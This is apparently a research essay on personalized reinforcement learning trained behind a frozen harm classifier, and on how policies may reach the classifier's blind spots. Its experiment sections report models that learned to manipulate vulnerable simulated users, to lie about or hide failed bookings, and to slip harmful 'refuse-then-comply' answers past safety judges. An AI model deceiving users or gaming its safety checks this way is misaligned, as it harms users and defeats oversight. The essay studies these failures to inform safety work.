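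When people honestly disagree about whether a response is harmful, there is no single correct label to compare the classifier's score with. One prompt in Pandit and colleagues' data asks how citizens in a dystopian novel could smuggle information past surveillance. The response mentions secret codes, hidden messages in art and the Tor browser. Their annotators labelled it unsafe because their guidelines count anything that could assist misuse as unsafe, whatever the user's intent. Both classifiers flagged it, which is correct under those guidelines but would be over-refusal to someone who considers the response harmless fiction.

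Annotators may give different labels because the harm depends on the reader or because they disagree about what $c$ should be. Telling them who the reader is helps separate the two cases. People who learn that a film is for a child with a phobia of firearms will probably agree about *Resident Evil*, so the original labels were missing a fact about the reader, and the response was in a blind spot for that child. If annotators know everything relevant about the reader and still disagree, they disagree about what $c$ should be, and a more accurate classifier cannot settle that.

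## Why many personal rewards find more errors than one

For a single user, hidden harm (the classifier's expected error) grows with the covariance between the personal reward and that error. When a system serves many users, the classifier keeps the same errors, but each user's policy climbs a different reward. The argument that this exposes more of the errors has three premises:

1. The classifier's errors go together with some quality that users value differently, such as thoroughness.
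2. Users' tastes differ enough that some of their rewards favour the responses with those errors.
3. Optimization is strong enough to make those responses common.

If all three hold, some personal policy will reach a blind spot that a policy optimized for everyone's average reward might never find.

### How tastes line up with errors

The factored reward $r_u = w_u \cdot \phi$ makes the connection between tastes and errors precise. Take the covariance of each shared feature with the error under the reference policy, and collect the results in a vector:

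$$g = \big(\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\phi_1, e),\; \dots,\; \text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\phi_K, e)\big)$$

Covariance is linear, so $\text{Cov}(r_u, e) = w_u \cdot g$. For weak optimization, the single-user formula then gives the rise in hidden harm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_u}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(w_u \cdot g \;-\; \lambda_u\, \text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\hat c, e)\Big)$$

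The term with $\lambda_u$ comes from the harm penalty and is the same for all users with the same multiplier. The part specific to the user's tastes is $\frac{1}{\beta}\, w_u \cdot g$.

Suppose that $\phi_1$ measures thoroughness, $\phi_2$ measures brevity and $g = (0.2, -0.2)$. Thorough responses then tend to be more harmful than their scores indicate, and brief responses less harmful. With $\beta = 1$, a user with weights $(1, 0)$ gets 0.2 points more hidden harm, and a user with weights $(0, 1)$ gets 0.2 points less. The policy for their average reward, which has weights $(0.5, 0.5)$, shows no change in hidden harm, so a developer who tests only that policy would see no sign of the problem.

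The mean over the two users is also zero. To first order, the mean over users always equals the value under the averaged reward, because the mean of $w_u \cdot g$ is the mean weight vector times $g$. Personalization spreads individual users around that value, so adding users raises the worst case but not necessarily the mean.

With stronger optimization the mean can move too. In the earlier three-response example, a filter left an ordinary response A and a harmful response C, which the classifier scores as safe and the reference policy gives about once in a thousand times. Take two users with $\beta = 0.5$ and compare their personal policies with one policy for the average of their rewards:

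| Reward of C minus reward of A, for each user | Share of C in each personal policy | Mean of the two | Share of C under the averaged reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 and −4 | 76% and almost 0% | 38% | 0.1% |
| +8 and 0 | over 99.9% and 0.1% | 50% | 76% |

In the first row, the two users' tastes cancel out, so the averaged reward doesn't favour C. In the second row, the averaged reward still favours C by 4 points, so both users get C, whereas under personal rewards the user who is indifferent to C doesn't get it. Personal rewards therefore raise the mean when they lead to a blind spot that the averaged reward misses, and they can lower it when the averaged reward would also lead there.

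All users share $g$, so a developer who had measured it could rank users by $w_u \cdot g$ before optimizing any policy, although the ranking would miss blind spots too rare to appear in the sample. There seem to be no published measurements of $g$ for a harm classifier and a set of personal features, so the premise that the classifier's errors correlate with users' tastes is plausible but untested.

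The covariance rule itself has support from real training runs. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for any "trait", meaning a measurable property of a model's responses:

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, t) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\, \Delta t]$$

Here $t$ is the amount of the trait in one response, $T$ is its average over the policy's responses, and $\omega$ is the factor by which a training step multiplies a response's probability. This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average trait of a population. The last term accounts for any change during training in the trait measured in a given response. A classifier's error on a given response doesn't change unless someone retrains the classifier, so this term is zero and only the covariance remains.

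Soubki, Tan and Cranmer first tested the rule in a small artificial setting with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. A trait that the reward ignored became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively. They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included a suggested answer, and they rewarded only correctness. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test, and the covariance estimate closely matched the measured change.

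The trait in that experiment was deference to the user, not a classifier's error, and each run had one reward. The experiment confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how large $g$ is for any real classifier.

### Number of users, diversity and strength

Discussions of this problem can easily run together the number of users, the diversity of their rewards and how hard the system optimizes each reward. If each of $N$ independent rewards has a 1% chance of reaching a blind spot, the chance that at least one does is

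$$1 - 0.99^{N}$$

which is 63% for 100 users. But users are rarely independent. If those 100 users share 10 distinct directions of taste, with 10 users to each, only 10 independent chances remain, and the figure drops to about 10%. The expected number of affected users is 1 in both cases. With shared directions, failures are less frequent, but each one affects 10 people at once.

The effective number of directions can be far below the number of features. One standard way to count it uses the variances $v_k$ of users' weights along uncorrelated directions:

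$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_k v_k\big)^2}{\sum_k v_k^2}$$

Ten directions with equal variance give 10, but two directions that carry 90% and 10% of the variance give only 1.2. Cai and colleagues found that a second feature helped slightly and further ones did not help noticeably, which suggests that real data supports very few directions. However, they measured how well features predict choices between ordinary replies. A feature that hardly matters there could still matter a lot once a policy optimizes it and produces replies that no user has compared.

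Even when users differ along only one direction, adding more of them makes the worst case worse, but slowly. If $w_u \cdot g$ is normally distributed across users, its largest value is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean among 100 users and about 3.9 among 10,000. Having a hundred times as many users therefore raises the worst case, measured from the mean, by roughly half. Either doubling the spread of users' tastes or halving $\beta$ doubles that distance from the mean, as long as optimization is weak enough for the first-order formula to hold. A small service with very different users and strong optimization may therefore have a worse worst case than a large one with similar users and weak optimization.

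In practice, the strength of optimization depends on how often responses are sampled as well as on $\beta$. The exact solution to the optimization problem can raise the probability of any response the reference policy might give, however rare, but reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses it has sampled. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how a behaviour spreads during reinforcement learning, based on its reward advantage and how common it was beforehand. In its equation, the log-odds of a behaviour that appears in a fraction $p$ of responses grow at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$. With a constant advantage, a behaviour that starts in 1 of 1,000 responses takes about nine times as long to reach half of them as one that starts in 1 of 100. A short training run for one user may therefore end before rare responses that exploit a blind spot become common, even if that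 user's reward strongly favours them.

### The same harm score can mean different things

A proxy point is the value of a learned score beyond which raising the score no longer improves what it is meant to measure. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues studied rewards that combine several reward models and found that the correlation between the models strongly affects where these points lie. If a proxy point depended only on its own score, developers could find it once and set the limit $\tau$ at a safe distance from it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the remedy of Moskovitz and colleagues as keeping the policy from passing each reward model's threshold of usefulness.

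The combined problem consists of the harm classifier and the personal reward, so the same classifier can have a different proxy point for each user. Consider again the users with weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with $\beta = 0.5$, and suppose that both policies have an average measured harm of −0.3. If errors average zero under the reference policy, and leaving aside the penalty's own effect, true harm is +0.1 for the first user and −0.7 for the second. Under the policy for the averaged reward, true harm is −0.3, which matches the measured harm. A developer who checked the classifier on that policy would find it accurate and would then approve the first user's policy, which is unsafe.

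Dai, Chen and colleagues also measured how a reward model's accuracy changes when optimization takes a policy outside the reward model's training data. They collected the policy's responses during training and separated those that contained a token without support in that data. For responses without such tokens, the reward model agreed with a gold model in 76% of comparisons. For the others it agreed in only 58%, when guessing would give 50%. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on. The experiment tested a reward model, not a harm classifier, but the finding probably applies to both. Different personal rewards can lead to different kinds of unsupported responses, so testing a classifier on one policy's responses would probably reveal little about its errors on another's.

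### Separate adapters or one shared policy

Whether one user's exploit reaches other users depends on how a system stores its personal policies. A system can give each user an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model. An exploit learned for one user then stays in that user's adapter, and others are affected only if their own training finds it too. Alternatively, a system can train a single policy that receives information about the user along with the prompt. Every user's reward then updates the same weights, so a style of answer that passes the classifier and pleases one user can turn up in answers to another.

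Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) train a shared policy in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*. The usual method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. They argue that this comparison favours common preferences over rare ones, so they replace the group average with the past average for the same preference. If responses for a rare preference usually earn 0.3, another response that earns 0.3 counts as average, even if responses for the majority usually earn 0.8. In tests on recommendations and text generation, the policy converged faster and earned higher rewards with this change.

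Serving rare preferences better helps people with unusual tastes, but optimizing them weakly may have accidentally limited harm. If some of those preferences point along $g$, serving them better produces more harm that the classifier misses. This is untested, because the tests measured how well the policy satisfied preferences and did not examine what happens with a harm classifier in place.

A shared policy may not spread every exploit to all users. A forum post, *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, argues that training on a mixture of objectives can produce either general strategies or a "conditional policy", which behaves differently in each setting. The outcome depends partly on how easily the model can tell the settings apart. By that reasoning, clear information about the user would tend to confine an exploit to the users it works on. This happened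 in one experiment, where a policy learned to target the 2% of simulated users who were vulnerable. Vague information, such as a profile estimated from ten comparisons, would make the exploit more likely to spread to other users. The post's argument is conceptual, and nobody seems to have tested it on personal rewards.

### A strategy that works for every user

With shared weights, the variety of users might itself favour exploiting the classifier. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward instead of just doing the task.

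An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows how this could happen. In the model, each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or relies on skills specific to that task. Suppose that reasoning about reward is rare at first but earns more, and that it transfers well between tasks while the specific skills hardly transfer. Each additional task then strengthens reward-seeking on all tasks, and above a critical number of tasks it becomes dominant. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the higher that number is. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar verbal argument that training may favour widely applicable patterns of thought because it reinforces them in more circumstances.

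Users in a personalized system are like the different tasks in work on reward-seeking. Their tastes differ, but the same harm classifier scores the responses to all of them, so satisfying the classifier may be the strategy that transfers from one user to another. This is an inference from that work, and these sources do not report it as a result.

The combined objective gives the inference some support. When one set of weights serves everyone, the push that users have in common comes from the average of their scores,

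$$\bar w \cdot \phi - \bar\lambda\, \hat c$$

where the bars denote averages over users. If half of the users like formality and the other half dislike it equally, those tastes cancel. If the same happens for every feature, $\bar w$ is zero and only the harm score remains. The one thing that all users then teach the shared weights is to produce low scores. If the scores are noisy, this lowers true harm by less than it lowers measured harm, just as it does for a single user.

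But a policy can also get low scores by writing harmless answers, and that habit transfers between users just as well as an exploit does. A commenter on *Physics of RL* made the related point that arithmetic generalizes across tasks without being reward-seeking. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* likewise predicts that simple patterns that are useful everywhere will have an advantage, and describes this as a chance to select for good traits. Training would favor an exploit only if it earned more reward than harmless writing, for instance by keeping content that users like. Users whose multiplier $\lambda_u$ is zero add no pressure to lower the classifier's score. Besides the classifier, users also share the features $\phi$ and any errors in them.

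The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. *Physics of RL* describes some of its assumptions as strong and unrealistic, and recommends testing them in small language models before developing the mathematics further. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI in which reward-seeking increased during reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after that stage of training.

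### How hard a system can push a personal reward

Research on personalization gives reasons to doubt that a system can optimize each personal reward hard, or in the direction of the user's tastes, as the case for many rewards assumes. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, consider reinforcement learning for every user infeasible at scale and expect systems to personalize at decoding time instead. They tested reward-guided decoding, which scores each candidate next token by its log-probability plus a multiple of the personal reward. This method considers only the tokens that the base model ranks highest, so it cannot produce a harmful response that depends on an unlikely token.

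Many of the personal rewards in these tests also predicted preferences poorly. On PRISM, where new users had about 15 comparisons each, the best personal reward model identified the preferred response 74% of the time, compared with 78% for a single model trained on everyone's data.

A reward model that ranks responses well may still fail to steer a language model. On a dataset of summaries, Rezk and colleagues measured how often each reward model ranked the preferred response higher, and how often the full decoding score, which includes the base model's probabilities, did the same. The two accuracies were only weakly related (Kendall's tau was between 0.08 and 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). One method's reward model was right 77% of the time, but its decoding score was right only 50% to 55% of the time, less often than the base model alone (62% to 65%). On another dataset,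 reward models that differed by 20 percentage points in accuracy led to text of almost identical quality.

So a policy may not move along $w_u$ even when the system has estimated $w_u$ well. A reward that steers the policy badly can still change the output in ways the user does not want, and hidden harm depends on how those changes correlate with the classifier's error. Scarce data can also make the rewards that the system optimizes differ more than the users do. This happens if the errors in estimating $w_u$ are independent of users' tastes, because they then widen the spread of $w_u \cdot g$. Pulling uncertain estimates towards the population average would reduce this effect.

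Rezk and colleagues found that, for models with at least 3 billion parameters, putting examples of a user's past choices into the prompt beat every reward-guided method. A system that personalizes this way has no personal reward $r_u$ to overoptimize. It might still reach blind spots, but the derivation with $w_u \cdot g$ would not apply to it directly.

Some rewards are hard to optimize even when they are accurate. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, studied this with simulated robots whose users preferred different styles of movement. Their method, CurriPO, optimizes an easier reward first, saves the resulting policy, and starts from that policy when optimizing a harder reward. At the end, each user receives the saved policy that scores highest on their own reward. In one test with 12 users who wanted different speeds, optimizing each user's reward in the ordinary way reached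 an average satisfaction of 0.34. CurriPO reached 0.51 in less than half the training time.

Kim and Choi's starting point supports the objection, because some users' policies would never get far enough to reach a blind spot, but their solution weakens it. If developers used such a method for language models, training on one user's reward could bring the policy close to a blind spot that training on another user's reward could not have reached alone. A saved policy that exploits the classifier could also go to many users, because they all choose from the same collection. And CurriPO measures its KL penalty from the saved policy at which each stage starts, so a series of small moves can end far from the original reference policy. These points are extrapolated from simulated locomotion, and language models may behave differently.

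The strongest objection seems to be that one averaged reward may do more damage than many personal ones. The averaged reward draws on everyone's data, and developers can optimize it for longer because they do so only once. As in the table above, a policy with $\beta = 0.5$ and an averaged reward that favours response C by 4 points gives C to every user 76% of the time. A personal policy with $\beta = 2$ gives C only 2% of the time, even to a user who values it 6 points more than A.

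In that case the weaker optimization matters far more than the diversity of tastes, and personalization is the safer design. A fair experiment on diversity should therefore give the personal policies and the averaged policy the same KL divergence from the reference policy. Otherwise, a difference in harm could come from the strength of optimization alone.

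## Experiments on training behind a harm filter

No published study has trained many personal policies against one frozen harm classifier and measured the resulting harm independently. The closest experiments each contain part of that design, and most were run to answer other questions.

### Learning which users to exploit

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful answers. In each round, the model held thousands of conversations with a second language model, which played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training made replies like those in the thumbs-up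 group more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down group less likely, and the next round began with the updated model.

They built four settings:

- In therapy talk, a user describes a problem such as gambling or a temptation to steal, and likes to hear encouragement.
- In booking assistance, the model tries to make a reservation, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see.
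- In action advice, a user is unsure whether to try something risky, and users who go ahead tend to enjoy it and rate the conversation higher.
- In political questions, the user's wording reveals an opinion, and the user likes agreement.

When every user rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to give them within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by mixing two kinds of users. Most rewarded sound advice, but the vulnerable ones, whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

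The model learned to target vulnerable users even when the profile didn't mention gullibility. In one follow-up, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the model learned to exploit the users who liked red faster than before. In another, nothing in the profile or the opening message distinguished the groups, so the model had to work out the user's type during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

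The ratings of vulnerable users act much like a personal reward here, although a single policy served everybody and there were only two kinds of users. In a footnote, Williams and colleagues write that if each user had a separate model, "one would expect the effects we study to only become worse", but they didn't test this. All of the feedback to a vulnerable user's model would then come from a vulnerable user, instead of 2% of it, which supports their prediction. But one person supplies far less feedback in total, so the model might never learn the harmful behaviour.

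A newer experiment shows that targeting depends on the information available to the policy. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small chat model, to comfort simulated users, whose emotional reactions served as the reward. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of such users from 0% to 50% and tested each trained model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a conflict. They used the community's verdict to determine who was at fault.

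When users' goals were hidden during training, the model became more likely to tell all at-fault posters that they were in the right, not just those seeking validation. The rate rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users in training. It rose almost as much for posters who explicitly asked for honesty (11 points) as for those who made no request (13 points). When users' goals were stated during training, the model endorsed validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault posters who had other goals.

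This agrees with the prediction that clear information about users confines an exploit to the people it works on, while vague information lets it spread. An arbitrary tag that marked each user's type did not produce targeting, which is harder to reconcile with the favourite-colour result. However, Zhang and colleagues tried this in only one run and regard the question as open. Their experiment also had no harm filter, so it doesn't show what a classifier would have let through.

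*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) trained separate policies for separate audiences, using two copies of the same model. One copy was trained on synthetic feedback from an audience of 90% Democrats and the other on synthetic feedback from an audience of 90% Republicans. On 160 survey questions that neither copy had seen, the two chose different answers 41% of the time with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 12% with a 7-billion one and 21% with a 20-billion one. For the smallest model, the gap remained large even on political topics left out of training.

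With lighter training, copies trained on the same contrasting audiences differed on only 3% to 4% of questions, so the divergence depended heavily on the strength of optimization. In single runs with an even smaller model, disagreement fell from 32% with separate feedback to 4% when both copies learned from the whole population. Different rewards can thus make copies of one model diverge, and averaging the rewards largely prevents this. However, Törnberg and colleagues measured political answers, and it is unknown whether policies that diverge in this way also reach different errors of a harm classifier.

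### Vetoing harmful conversations

Williams and colleagues also put a filter into their training loop. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations and vetoed those it considered harmful, so that a good rating from the user no longer reinforced them. They compared four designs:

- A plain veto asked in general terms whether the model's behaviour was harmful.
- A constitutional veto asked the same thing but supplied a set of written principles.
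- A five-point veto rated harm from 1 to 5 and removed every conversation above 2.
- A negative veto used the plain question but treated vetoed conversations as thumbs-down instead of discarding them.

The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four was clearly the best. The benefits of the five-point scale and negative training weren't additive when the two were combined.

In the booking setting, the model trained without a filter learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had not. With a filter, it stopped lying and instead learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they wanted to travel in such weather. A user who drops the plan never hears about the booking error and so has no reason to give a bad rating. The judge could have caught this, because it had access to the tool's error messages and its instructions listed hiding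 errors as an example of deception.

To find out why the vetoes achieved so little, Williams and colleagues looked at the conversations that passed them. Problematic behaviour was still common in the booking and action advice conversations. The judge did not recognize the subtler steering, so in these two settings the policy had learned problematic behaviour that the filter missed.

The therapy-talk and political-question settings both failed in a different way. The conversations that passed the judge were much less problematic than the model's average output, so the judge was catching most of the harm. But the model still learned from borderline conversations and then produced clearly harmful ones. This was possible because the veto applied only to training data. If the same judge had also screened the model's answers to users, it would probably have blocked many of them. These two settings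 therefore provide little evidence about blind spots, but they show that filtering training data is a weaker safeguard than limiting outputs.

The measurement also has a weakness, because GPT-4o-mini supplied both the vetoes and most of the harm scores. The scoring questions were more specific than the veto question. If the model can report whether an assistant discouraged a booking but passes the same conversation as harmless, the veto question may have caused the failure. A harm classifier with a fixed definition of harm could fail in the same way whenever a policy learns a kind of harmful behavior that the definition doesn't describe well.

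Ordinary safety training could not replace the filter. Williams and colleagues mixed in examples from two public datasets of human preferences about harmful and harmless answers. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour in therapy conversations fell only a little. They did improve the model's results on standard benchmarks, which made it look safer than it was.

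Those benchmarks were poor detectors of the harmful behaviour. Two tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one test of toxic language often showed no change after training on user feedback. In the run with 2% vulnerable users, the trained model's scores did not differ from the original model's. Zhang and colleagues also found that standard tests of sycophancy and empathy mostly missed the shift they had measured. A personalized system needs tests that include the profiles of the users it might harm, because a generic prompt may not trigger the behaviour.

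It is unclear how common such failures are outside a simulation, because in this one the booking tool always failed and language models played all the users. Williams and colleagues say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to measure how often it does. Feedback training also made Gemma-2 models more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters, so the effect was not limited to one small model.

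### Training directly against a safety judge

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether reinforcement learning shifts a model's harmful responses toward ones that a classifier misses. Jev is a commercial safety judge that takes a prompt and a response and returns the probability $p$ that the response is harmful. To save money, a system can accept Jev's confident verdicts and send only the uncertain ones to a stronger model. Lee and colleagues treated a verdict as confident if $p$ was below 0.07 or at least 0.93. A "confident miss" is a harmful response that Jev scores below 0.07, so it never reaches the stronger model.

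In a first check on responses that people had already labelled, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. The Safe RLHF cost model made the opposite error and flagged nearly everything. A newer version of Jev still confidently passed 29 harmful responses in the same data, so a routine update did not fix the problem. Widening the band of uncertain verdicts reduced the misses to 1.9% of harmful responses, but the stronger model would then have had to read 63% of all responses.

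Other classifiers missed many of the same harmful responses as Jev. Llama-Guard-3, an open safety classifier from Meta, missed 10.9% of the harmful responses when Lee and colleagues let it refer as many cases to a stronger model as Jev did. If its errors were independent of Jev's, it would have missed about 3 of the 30 responses Jev missed, but it missed 15. WildGuard, another open classifier, missed 16 of them. Combining classifiers would therefore catch fewer of these responses than their separate error rates suggest.

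Lee and colleagues then used Jev as a reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps of GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt. Harmful prompts made up 40% of the total, and the basic reward on them was $1 - p$. On the remaining prompts, they rewarded the model for not refusing. Two other judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, scored the responses but did not affect the reward, so their scores could reveal harm that Jev missed.

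The quantity of interest is passed harm, the fraction of responses to harmful prompts that are harmful by another judge's label and that Jev confidently passes. It is a product:

$$\text{passed harm} = \text{rate of harmful responses} \times \text{share of those that Jev passes}$$

The share of harmful responses that Jev passes can wrongly suggest that the policy is learning to evade it, because the share can rise even as passed harm falls. In one Llama run with the basic reward, Jev passed 14% of harmful responses during the first 50 steps and 18% in the second half of training. Harmful responses fell from 10.3% to 3.0% of all responses, so passed harm dropped from 1.48% to 0.54%. Lee and colleagues call this pattern concentration. Training reduced both the harm that Jev detected and the harm it missed, but the detected harm fell faster. They use "escape" only for a statistically significant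 rise in passed harm.

They ran 23 training runs with different rewards:

| Reward on harmful prompts | Model and runs | Passed harm by Qwen3Guard | Passed harm by gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | Llama, 7 | Fell in all 7 | Fell in 6 |
| Jev's probability | Qwen, 4 | Fell in all 4 | Fell in all 4 |
| Jev's verdict as 0 or 1 | Llama, 2 | Rose significantly in both | Rose in both |
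| Jev's probability, with GPT-4o-mini deciding uncertain cases | Llama, 2 | Rose in both, not significantly | Rose in both |
| Jev's probability, with GPT-4o-mini deciding uncertain cases | Qwen, 2 | Fell in both, not significantly | Fell in both |
| GPT-4o-mini's verdict as 0 or 1 | Llama, 2 | Rose in both, not significantly | Rose in one, fell in one |
| GPT-4o-mini's verdict as 0 or 1 | Qwen, 2 | Fell in both, not significantly | Fell in both |
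| WildGuard's probability | Llama, 2 | Hardly changed | Rose in both, significantly in one |

Jev's probability prevented escape in all 11 runs, as judged by Qwen3Guard's labels, and the decline was statistically significant in 7 of them. The runs covered weaker and stronger optimization and both versions of Jev, and four of them added a reward for helpfulness on the harmless prompts. Adding that reward gave the best overall result on Llama. Attacks from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, succeeded 28.7% of the time before training and at most 3.3% afterwards, and on ordinary instructions an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

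Rounding the same judge's output to 0 or 1 was enough to produce escape. In one run, the share of responses that were harmful barely changed, from 17.1% to 16.5%, but the share of these that Jev passed rose from 14% to 24%. As a result, harmful responses that Jev passed rose from 2.4% to 3.9% of the total. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all its responses earn the same reward. This happened for 92% of the harmful prompts with the rounded reward, compared with 70% to 75% with the unrounded probability, so the policy had much less information for learning to be safer. HarmBench attacks still succeeded less often than before training, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have accepted the rounded reward.

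The rise under the rounded reward was significant only for medical and mental-health prompts, where the change measured by gpt-oss was not significant. Lee and colleagues identified this pattern after the fact and did not test the rounded reward on Qwen.

WildGuard was the clearest example of a classifier with a blind spot. Early in one run, it passed 10% of the responses that gpt-oss labelled harmful, and later it passed 66%. Most of the responses behind the increase opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so an evaluation using Qwen3Guard alone would have missed the problem. WildGuard's reward was also a probability, so a graded reward doesn't guarantee safety with every classifier.

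Human annotators found less harm than the automated judges did. Two annotators examined 200 responses from the end of two runs with Jev's probability. Of the 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged, only 8 were harmful according to the final human labels. In the whole sample, Jev had confidently passed 10 responses that the final labels marked as harmful. GPT-4o-mini flagged none of the 10, and the much stronger models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each flagged one. But the annotators agreed poorly with each other, and they never both labelled the same one of the 10 harmful. Some of the blind spot that Jev and these models seem to share may therefore consist of responses whose harmfulness people dispute. The audit did not cover the rounded reward or WildGuard, so the evidence for escape rests on automated labels.

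The reassuring results of these 11 runs may not carry over to personal rewards, because on harmful prompts the policy earned reward only for a low harm score and never for matching a user's taste for harmful content. The term $\text{Cov}(r_u, e)$ is therefore absent from the covariance formula for hidden harm, and the formula roughly predicts the observed result, in which true harm fell, but by less than measured harm. A personal reward restores that term. The helpfulness reward doesn't test the term's effect, because Lee and colleagues applied it only to prompts that were not harmful. They also used one common reward, so the study contains no variation between users.

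*Don't Walk the Line* (2025) reports a similarly encouraging result, with a similar limitation. In one experiment, models trained only on a safety classifier's score became less harmful, as judged by a separate language model. This held for every model tested, although the smallest, with half a billion parameters, lost about a third of its helpfulness score. Evidently, training against a frozen classifier doesn't always lead models to exploit it. But the judge's scores would not reveal harmful outputs that both the classifier and the judge miss, and Jev's misses were largely of that kind.

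### Personalized reward models on safety benchmarks

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *When Personalization Meets Reality* that personalization can reduce performance on safety and reasoning benchmarks by up to 20%, which may look like direct evidence of the problem. They took a reward model that already ranked safe and well-reasoned answers highly, trained it further on one user's preferences at a time, and tested it on RewardBench, a collection of paired answers in which one is known to be better. On two datasets with synthetic users, the personalized models predicted those users' choices better than before but more often ranked the worse answer higher on safety and reasoning. On a dataset of summaries rated by real annotators, who disagreed with each other much less than the synthetic users did, the scores hardly changed.

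In this test, the reward model got worse at preferring safe answers. No language model generated text, and there was no harm classifier to exploit. A simpler explanation is that further training on one person's preferences overwrote some of what the reward model had learned earlier. Reasoning also declined, which fits this explanation better than a blind spot does. Personalization does not change a shared harm classifier, so this kind of decline would not affect its scores.

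A personal reward that no longer scores safe answers above harmful ones does less to keep its policy away from harmful answers, so the objective depends more on the classifier to prevent them. If the harmful answers that the reward now scores highly include some that the classifier misses, $\text{Cov}(r_u, e)$ goes up. Dong and colleagues didn't optimize a policy against any of their reward models, so the size of this effect is unknown.

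### Feedback from real users

Companies have trained models on real users' reactions, but with one reward for all users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment at Meta with a 70-billion-parameter language model. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji from users of the Meta AI chatbot, and optimized the language model for this reward together with a helpfulness reward and a safety reward. They set the weight on the heart reward to 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and kept the other two weights fixed.

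In a live test, the highest weight on the heart reward increased heart reactions by 28%. It also taught the model to say goodbye at odd moments, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. Replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. The heart and safety rewards were negatively correlated, and the safety score fell at both nonzero weights. One reason is that users rarely reward a refusal, even when refusing is right. Removing such examples from the training data with a small safety classifier helped only slightly.

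This shows that real users' tastes can conflict with a safety model, but the damage was visible in that model's score, so Safe RLHF's adjustable multiplier would have counteracted it. Harm that the score missed would require hearts to correlate with the safety model's errors, and Han and colleagues report no independent measurement that would show whether they do.

Another production team decided against optimizing directly for user signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that models that predict these signals, such as a thumbs-up, were too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so the reward model learned to score flattery highly. The team used these models only for additional scores when ranking candidate responses.

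The best-known deployed failure is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw users' stored memories worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that memory does so in general.

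Offline evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and user results, and none of the tests it used to decide whether a model could launch measured sycophancy.

In this case, one model served all users, and the safeguard that failed was one of several rewards. The case therefore shows a safeguard losing influence in a weighted mix, not a policy exploiting a classifier's blind spot. A hard constraint would have resisted that loss of influence, but only if its classifier had labeled sycophancy as harmful.

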